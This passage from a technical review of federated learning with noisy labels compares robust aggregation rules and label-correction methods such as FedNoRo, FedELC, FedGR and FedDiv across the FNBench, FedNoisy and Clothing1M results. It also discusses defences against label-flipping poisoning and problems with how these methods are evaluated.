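| Data, split and noise | FedAvg | Geometric median | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet $\beta = 1$, symmetric up to 40% | 73.4% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 63.3% | 34.1% |
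| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet $\beta = 1$, symmetric up to 80% | 54.2% | 54.3% | 56.0% | 43.1% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-10, shards, pair flips up to 40% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 38.2% | 42.0% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-100, shards, symmetric up to 40% | 32.3% | 33.0% | 11.0% | 24.4% | 1.5% |

Krum does so badly because it keeps one of the ten models in each round and discards the other nine. When the data is split into shards, the client that trained the kept model has at most five of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The trimmed mean also discards a lot of information. Jiang and colleagues configured it for 30% bad clients, which presumably left four of the ten values for each parameter. The median helped slightly when noise was heavy but did badly when clients had few classes. The geometric median, which MaskedOptim uses, performed similarly to FedAvg.

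Robust rules may not even be the best choice against label flipping. Their designers wanted protection from "Byzantine" clients, which may send the server anything at all. An attacker who changes only labels is more limited. Let $g$ be the honest clients' average update, $\tilde g$ the attackers' average update and $\delta$ the attackers' share of equally weighted clients. If no attacker's update is further than $A$ from $g$, the plain average is off by

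$$\lVert (1-\delta)\,g + \delta\,\tilde g - g \rVert = \delta\,\lVert \tilde g - g\rVert \le \delta A .$$

With 10% attackers, the error is at most a tenth of $A$. But a robust rule can be far from the honest average just because honest clients differ. Peng, Li and colleagues prove that under label poisoning, the plain average has a better error bound than leading robust rules if the clients' data differ enough. This bound is on the overall training objective, though, and accuracy on one class can still be very poor when the overall error is small, as it was with the dogs.

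Another option is to make the updates more alike before applying a robust rule. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) does this by averaging them in small random groups. However, one attacker can corrupt its whole group's average. With 20 clients in pairs, three attackers can affect three of the ten groups, which doubles their share from 15% to 30%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that grouping cannot guarantee more similar updates in every round, even without attackers.

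Robust rules also require most of the clients in each round to be honest. In *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks*, Pham, Dayaratne and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 radio devices that learn to detect whether a channel is in use. Thirty of the 100 were malicious and ten of the 100 took part in each round, so attackers should have had a majority in about four rounds out of 100. When they did, the median and the trimmed mean failed and accuracy dropped sharply.

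### Which safeguards still work

Confidence thresholds offer little protection. Carlini attacked systems with a threshold of 0.95, as did Liu, Yuan and colleagues, and in both cases the wrong pseudo-labels passed the threshold because the model had become confident in them. FedGR's threshold of 0.9 would probably fail in the same way, though neither study included it.

Filtering out suspicious clients has worked in some tests. Tolpegin and colleagues compared the parts of the clients' updates that affect a suspected class. The attackers formed a separate group on a two-dimensional plot, even when they made up only 2% of clients. However, all the clients had similar data. Peng, Li and colleagues found that LFighter, a newer filter that also looks for clusters of updates, works less well when clients' data differ strongly.

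Liu, Yuan and colleagues select clients whose updates resemble the global model's and give more weight to models that do well on a test set at the server. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, this defence reduced the success rate of their main attack on CIFAR-10 to 12%. They tested the defence against this attack only on IID data, although the attack was strongest on non-IID data.

The filters in label-correction methods are designed to detect honest mistakes, and a consistent attacker may not trigger them. FedNed flags uncertain models, and FedCorr flags widely scattered predictions. A client that labels every truck "automobile" and everything else correctly could have a confident model with tightly clustered predictions. FedCorr might then treat the client as clean, leave its labels alone and use it for fine-tuning. FedNoRo's per-class losses seem more likely to expose the client, because the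 mislabeled trucks would raise its loss on "automobile". But each client reports its own losses, so an attacker could lie about them. These are inferences from how the methods work.

A server can filter out poisoned updates more easily if it has some clean data. Pham and colleagues used 200 correctly labelled samples to train deliberately poisoned models, then rejected devices whose updates resembled those models. This caught every attacker in a test where 70% of devices were malicious and reported all channels the same way. It worked much less well against attacks on few channels. With 30% malicious devices, it caught every poisoned update when attackers mislabelled eight of 16 channels, but missed 99% when they mislabelled one.

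Testing each update on the server's clean samples, channel by channel, exposed most of these narrow attacks. When attackers targeted two channels, it caught all of them after about round 50 of 100. Some got through earlier, when honest updates still differed widely. A method that starts relabelling early could therefore use a poisoned model before the server detects the attack.

FedSO's out-of-fold scoring doesn't require clean data, but it probably offers less protection. Its teachers could learn the attackers' rule from other images, just as they learn shared honest mistakes. The teachers' predictions would then conflict with an honest client's correct "truck" labels. The client could wrongly conclude that its annotators confuse trucks with automobiles, and give those labels less weight. FedSO lost little accuracy when clients shared the same artificial errors, but those errors weren't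 designed to cause harm.

A correction that doesn't depend on any trained model would be harder to poison. The radio devices receive pseudo-labels from the global model, but they can also measure the energy of each signal, which is usually higher when a channel is in use. In the system Pham and colleagues designed, each device changes the pseudo-labels that conflict most strongly with this measurement. Accuracy was 78% without this correction and at least 95% with it, but fell to 88.7% on raw signals when devices changed too many labels. Attackers who poison the global model cannot alter an honest device's measurements. However, the detailed attack results are for devices whose data came with labels, so they don't show how much the energy check alone would limit an attack.

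## How the methods rank when others test them

The methods compared here differ mainly in which labels they change and which model supplies the replacements. The table's third column shows whether that model had already trained on the label it is used to check or replace.

| Method | Source of the new label | Trained on the old label? | Labels affected | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Global model | Yes | Those that contradict the client's centroids | Soft |
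| FedCorr | Global model | Yes | High-loss labels at noisy clients | Hard |
| FedDiv | Global model | Yes | Those a shared loss filter flags | Hard |
| FLR | Global and local models | Yes | All, through an extra term in the loss | Soft |
| FedGR | Global model | Yes | Those that look wrong, or all at very noisy clients | Hard, often mixed with the given label |
| FedNoRo | Global model | Yes | All at noisy clients, alongside the given labels | Soft |
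| FedELC | Local model | Yes | All at noisy clients | Soft |
| FedGSCA | Global model | Yes | Those a shared loss filter flags | Hard |
| FedSO | None, labels only gain or lose weight | No | None | – |
| Google's keyword spotter | Separate teacher | There was no old label | All clips that pass a filter | Soft |

They also differ in what they need and in what each client sends besides its model:

| Method | Main safeguard | Clean clients or data needed | Sent to the server |
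|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Pseudo-labels stay fixed during local training | None, but needs a noise rate | Class centroids |
| FedCorr | Long fine-tuning on cleaner clients | Some fairly clean clients | One score |
| FedDiv | Shared filter, agreement between two models | None | Six numbers describing the losses |
| FLR | Averages of earlier predictions | None | Nothing |
| FedGR | Losses pooled at the server, 0.9 threshold | None | An average loss and an identifier for every image |
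| FedNoRo | Less weight for unusual noisy clients | Some cleaner clients | Average loss per class |
| FedELC | Penalty for leaving the given label | Some cleaner clients | Average loss per class |
| FedGSCA | Separate threshold for each class | None | Numbers describing the losses |
| FedSO | Teachers that never saw the label | Half of each class's labels right | A few summary numbers |
| Google's keyword spotter | Clues from the user's behaviour | Annotated recordings on the server | Nothing |

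FedGR sends the most detail about individual images. The losses it sends may reveal how a client's data are distributed, since Wu and colleagues found that losses are higher for rare classes. This casts doubt on the argument in *Learning Locally, Revising Globally* that sending this detail is harmless because losses don't reveal the distribution.

### Two benchmarks

Most of the results so far come from the team that designed the method. Two benchmarks instead run many methods under common conditions.

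Jiang and colleagues tested eighteen methods for FNBench: three general federated methods, four robust aggregation rules, six methods designed for pooled data, which each client runs separately, and five federated methods for noisy labels. The six data sets cover three kinds of noise: artificial flips in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and AG News, human errors in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, and errors in labels taken from sellers' keywords in Clothing1M. The artificial noise consists of symmetric flips, pair flips, or a mixture in which half the clients have each type. The score is the average F1 over the last ten rounds and three runs, except on Clothing1M.

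FNBench isn't entirely independent of the methods it tests. Jiang, who led the benchmark, also led the work on FedELC, and co-author Wu led the work on FedNoRo. Both methods rank well. But FedLSR, an earlier method of Jiang's, never got above 5.5% on CIFAR-100 with artificial noise, so the benchmark authors' own methods don't all do well. They left out FedNed on the grounds that it relies on a perfectly labelled data set at the server, although FedNed needs only unlabelled images there.

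The other benchmark, *FedNoisy* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), has 20 basic settings, which combine five kinds of labels with four ways of splitting the data. The labels are either clean or have symmetric or asymmetric noise, which follows one pattern everywhere or arises separately at each client. When it arises separately, each client confuses only classes it holds. FedNoRo is the only one of the nine methods designed for federated learning. The table gives accuracy for plain FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with ten clients.

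| Labels | Even split | Unequal amounts | Dirichlet, $\beta = 0.1$ | Three classes per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.8% | 91.3% | 78.7% | 73.1% |
| 40% symmetric, one pattern | 65.1% | 64.3% | 30.4% | 33.0% |
| 40% asymmetric, one pattern | 57.9% | 57.1% | 42.0% | 44.1% |
| 30 to 50% symmetric, separate | 65.5% | 62.9% | 26.1% | 17.3% |

Giving clients unequal amounts of data hardly affects performance, but giving them different classes hurts it badly, especially when labels are noisy. Asymmetric noise is usually harder to handle than symmetric noise when data is pooled. The same is true when data is split evenly among clients, but symmetric noise is harder when clients hold different classes.

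Liang and colleagues conclude from their CIFAR-10 results that separate noise is harder than one shared pattern on every non-IID split, but their CIFAR-100 results don't support this for asymmetric noise. With 50 classes per client, FedAvg reached 47.0% with separate noise and 40.5% with the shared pattern.

### No method wins everywhere

In FNBench, FedELC had the highest score in nine of the twelve CIFAR-10 settings with artificial noise. On CIFAR-100, it led in only two of twelve, while Co-teaching, which does not change labels, led in six.

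Plain FedAvg ranked third of the eighteen methods on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet split ($\beta = 1$) and symmetric noise of up to 40%. It fell to twelfth when the noise rose to 80%.

The results with human errors are more surprising, because about 40% of the labels in both CIFAR-N sets are wrong. On evenly split data, FedAvg had the highest score of all on CIFAR-10N (88.4%) and on CIFAR-100N (57.2%). The picture changed when each client had only a few shards of the data:

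| Data, split | FedAvg | FedNoRo | FedELC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, even | 88.4% | 87.1% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, shards | 64.1% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100N, even | 57.2% | 55.6% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-100N, shards | 44.2% | 52.7% | 53.1% |

FedNoRo and FedELC help here only when the classes are unevenly spread. Both use logit adjustment, which would be useful even if every label were right. FNBench doesn't include FedAvg with logit adjustment, so nobody can tell how much of the 14-point lead on CIFAR-10N comes from dealing with wrong labels.

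Jiang and colleagues also tried an addition that doesn't correct labels. They had noticed that label noise makes a network's features vary along fewer directions, so they penalized features that rise and fall together. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise of up to 40%, the penalty raised FedAvg from 73.4% to 75.7% and Co-teaching from 72.9% to 77.8%, but left FedELC at 74.2%, so FedELC fell from first of the three to last.

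Margins of about a point mean little, because FNBench reports FedELC scores of 74.8%, 74.1% and 74.2% in three tables for what appears to be the same setting.

Liang and colleagues scored methods on what appear to be five tests, giving 1 point for being in the top group for accuracy, 2 for the second group and 4 otherwise, so lower totals are better. Symmetric cross-entropy, the loss that FedSO's student also uses, scored 7. Co-teaching scored 8, FedNoRo 17 and ordinary training 18. FedNoRo was in the top group on Clothing1M but did worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. Symmetric cross-entropy was also among the fastest methods, while Co-teaching has to train two networks. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend symmetric cross-entropy and a similar loss, generalized cross-entropy, as baselines for new methods.

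Symmetric cross-entropy isn't a safe default. In FNBench, it did very well with noise of up to 80%, but it was almost 5 points behind FedAvg on evenly split CIFAR-10N.

### The same methods in other hands

The FedGR and FedSO papers retested FedNoRo, and the FedSO paper also retested FedELC. The FNBench rows give F1 scores averaged over its twelve settings, and the FedGR rows give accuracy averaged over six noise settings.

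| Test | FedAvg | FedNoRo | FedELC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNBench, CIFAR-10 | 60.9% | 65.6% | 67.5% |
| FNBench, CIFAR-100 | 35.7% | 37.9% | 37.6% |
| FedGR paper, CIFAR-10, IID | 65.3% | 61.1% | – |
| FedGR paper, CIFAR-10, non-IID | 49.8% | 45.2% | – |
| FedGR paper, CIFAR-100, IID | 40.2% | 29.5% | – |
| FedGR paper, CIFAR-100, non-IID | 36.8% | 26.6% | – |
| FedSO paper, CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 66.9% | 76.5% |
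| FedSO paper, CIFAR-100 | 40.7% | 42.5% | 39.5% |
| FedSO paper, CIFAR-10N | 69.1% | 65.5% | 70.2% |
| FedSO paper, CIFAR-100N | 50.9% | 51.5% | 48.8% |

A lack of clean clients may explain some of this. FedNoRo and FedELC sort clients into a clean and a noisy group, but in the artificial-noise tests by Peng and colleagues, every client has 40% wrong labels, so sorting them isn't useful. FedNed had a similar problem in these tests. It never flagged a client, so it ran as FedAvg throughout.

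Clean clients cannot fully explain FedNoRo's results. In half of the noisy settings in *Learning Locally, Revising Globally*, 40% of the clients had no wrong labels. With an even split of CIFAR-10 and asymmetric noise at the other 60% of clients, FedNoRo reached 71.8%, against 83.5% for FedAvg. FedNoRo's average also combines results that differ between noise levels. When the noisy clients instead had 50 to 100% symmetric noise, FedNoRo beat FedAvg by 1.7 points on the even split and by 12.2 points on the non-IID split.

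Unsuitable settings are another possible cause. In the asymmetric test, FedNoRo reached only 72.5% in its best round, so memorizing wrong labels after a good start doesn't explain its poor result. The FedGR experiments gave it a warm-up of 100 rounds, compared with the 10 to 20 Wu and colleagues had used, and ran all methods with the optimizer settings chosen for FedGR. The paper doesn't include a FedNoRo run on clean labels, which would have shown whether the method trained properly under those conditions.

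Such choices affect the baselines in all these tests. FNBench mostly uses the settings from each method's original paper, whether or not they suit the new data. FedProx, which is FedAvg plus a penalty that keeps clients' models close to the global one, had a penalty weight of 0.1 in FNBench and 1 in the FedGR tests. For the share of examples that Co-teaching drops, the FedGR team used the expected noise rate of the noisy clients on CIFAR, while FNBench used 20% everywhere.

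The starting network can matter even more. Peng and colleagues reran several methods from FedSO's pretrained encoder:

| Method | CIFAR-10, original start | CIFAR-10, shared encoder | CIFAR-100, original start | CIFAR-100, shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedCorr | 76.0% | 75.0% | 51.8% | 56.1% |
| FedNoRo | 66.9% | 73.2% | 42.5% | 46.0% |
| FedELC | 76.5% | 74.7% | 39.5% | 49.0% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 81.8% | 82.1% | 54.6% | 62.4% |

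FedELC, which had trailed FedAvg by a point, gained more than 9 points on CIFAR-100. All three methods that revise labels or add the model's predictions to them still scored below symmetric cross-entropy, which uses the given labels unchanged.

### How long the clients train

The tests also train for very different lengths of time. The third column gives the average number of training passes over each client's data, calculated from the number of rounds, the share of clients in each round and the passes per round.

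| Test on CIFAR-10 | Clients, and how many per round | Passes over the data | Clients without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNBench | 100, 10 | 60 | Only the first, then rising rates |
| FedGR paper | 100, 10 | 500 | 40% or none |
| FedSO paper | 20, all | 1,000 | None |
| FedNoisy | 10, all | 2,500 | None |

A network may not memorize many wrong labels in 60 passes, which would help FedAvg in FNBench. In the FedSO tests, FedAvg reached 80.3% over its best ten rounds and then fell to 72.8%. That 7.5-point drop is larger than many methods' gains over FedAvg.

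FedELC and FedNoRo seem to have an advantage when training is very short. Jiang and colleagues varied the batch size on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise of up to 40%. The average client has 500 images, so one pass takes 16 training steps with batches of 32 and 4 with batches of 128.

| Batch size | FedAvg | FedNoRo | FedELC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 64.3% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
| 64 | 73.4% | 73.3% | 74.1% |
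| 32 | 79.5% | 78.3% | 77.9% |

FedELC is 5.5 points ahead of FedAvg with the largest batches and 1.6 points behind with the smallest, so at this noise level much of its advantage disappears once the clients take enough training steps. All these results may mean that FedAvg does relatively badly when training is too short to learn the classes or long enough to memorize the wrong labels, and relatively well in between. Nobody has tested this by varying only the length of training.

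### Best round or last ten rounds

Some papers report accuracy from the best round, as Xu and colleagues did for FedCorr, and others report the average over the last ten rounds, as Yang and colleagues did for RoFL. The figures in these two papers therefore aren't comparable.

FedDiv, which reached 93.7% on evenly split CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise at 60% of the clients, shows how much this choice can matter. The next table shows the same noise on a non-IID split:

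| Method | Best round | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| FedGR | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| FedDiv | 80.8% | 26.9% |
| Co-teaching | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| FedAvg | 75.1% | 70.0% |
| FedCorr | 64.1% | 57.9% |
| FedNoRo | 61.2% | 59.0% |

FedDiv ranks second of the nine methods in the paper when judged by its best round, but last when judged by its last ten rounds. Its best accuracy varied by only about a point between the three runs, and all of them must have collapsed afterwards, so the drop wasn't due to one unlucky run. Averaged over all six noisy non-IID settings, FedDiv's accuracy is 3 points higher than FedAvg's on best rounds and 25 points lower on the last ten.

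Confirmation bias could explain this collapse, but the paper doesn't report how many of FedDiv's labels were right before and after the peak, so an unstable filter or unsuitable training settings could also be the cause.

*Learning Locally, Revising Globally* gives two reasons for judging methods by their last ten rounds instead of their best round. In practice, nobody can use the test set to decide when to stop training, and the accuracy of many methods swings widely from round to round. Taking the maximum of such a curve also favors methods that had a lucky round. The best round is still informative for a federation that can verify some of its labels. If a group of hospitals had a few hundred scans with verified diagnoses, it could stop training near the peak, and its accuracy with FedDiv would be closer to the best-round 80.8% than to the 26.9% from the last ten rounds.

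Whether a comparison uses a method's best rounds or its last rounds matters less when the method is stable. In Peng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FedSO scored 0.2 points higher in its best ten rounds than in its last ten, while FedRG scored 2.1 points higher.

### Clothing1M

The methods differ much less on the real errors in Clothing1M. FNBench reports each method's best accuracy after 40 rounds, and the FedGR paper reports average accuracy over the last ten of 200 rounds.

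| Method | FNBench, random split | FedGR paper, even split | FedGR paper, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 69.3% | 69.6% | 67.9% |
| FedProx | 67.6% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| DivideMix | 70.1% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| FedCorr | 69.9% | 69.8% | 60.4% |
| RoFL | 71.8% | – | – |
| FedNoRo | 70.5% | – | – |
| FedELC | 71.6% | – | – |
| FedDiv | – | 67.7% | 65.8% |
| FedGR | – | 71.2% | 68.5% |

On the non-IID split, FedGR scored 68.52% and FedProx, which has no defence against wrong labels, scored 68.18%. Both varied by more than a point between runs, so the difference isn't meaningful. FedCorr, FedDiv and DivideMix all did worse than FedAvg on this split.

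The gains may be small partly because these experiments leave little time for memorization. In the FedGR tests, each of the 500 clients takes part about four times and makes two passes over its images each time, so the network trains on each image about eight times. FedAvg ended only 0.6 points below its best round on the even split, compared with 9 points on CIFAR-10 with heavy symmetric noise. But this can't be the whole reason. Liang and colleagues trained FedAvg for 750 passes over a subset of 64,000 Clothing1M images and still finished at 71.0%. Their smaller subset and separately tuned learning rate make the two results hard to compare.

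Accuracy on this data set depends far more on how the classes are divided among clients than on the choice of method. In FedNoisy, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 71.0% on an even split to 53.7% when each client had five of the 14 classes, and to 48.4% on a Dirichlet split with $\beta = 0.1$.

Tests on Clothing1M can't show whether a method would correct labeling mistakes specific to one client. Experimenters have to divide the images among clients by their given labels because the true labels are unknown, and *Learning Locally, Revising Globally* says this gives every client the same transition matrix.

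That isn't quite right for the non-IID split, where the matrices do differ between clients. If 30% of the images labelled "windbreaker" are really hoodies, that share will be about the same at every client. But if a client receives images labelled "windbreaker" and none labelled "hoodie", all of its hoodies are mislabelled, whereas only some are at a client that receives both. These differences come from how the experimenters divided the images, not from the habits of different sellers.

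CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N have the same limitation, because the workers labelled the images before anyone divided them among clients. None of these four comparisons uses data in which each client's own annotators made the errors, as they would in a group of hospitals.
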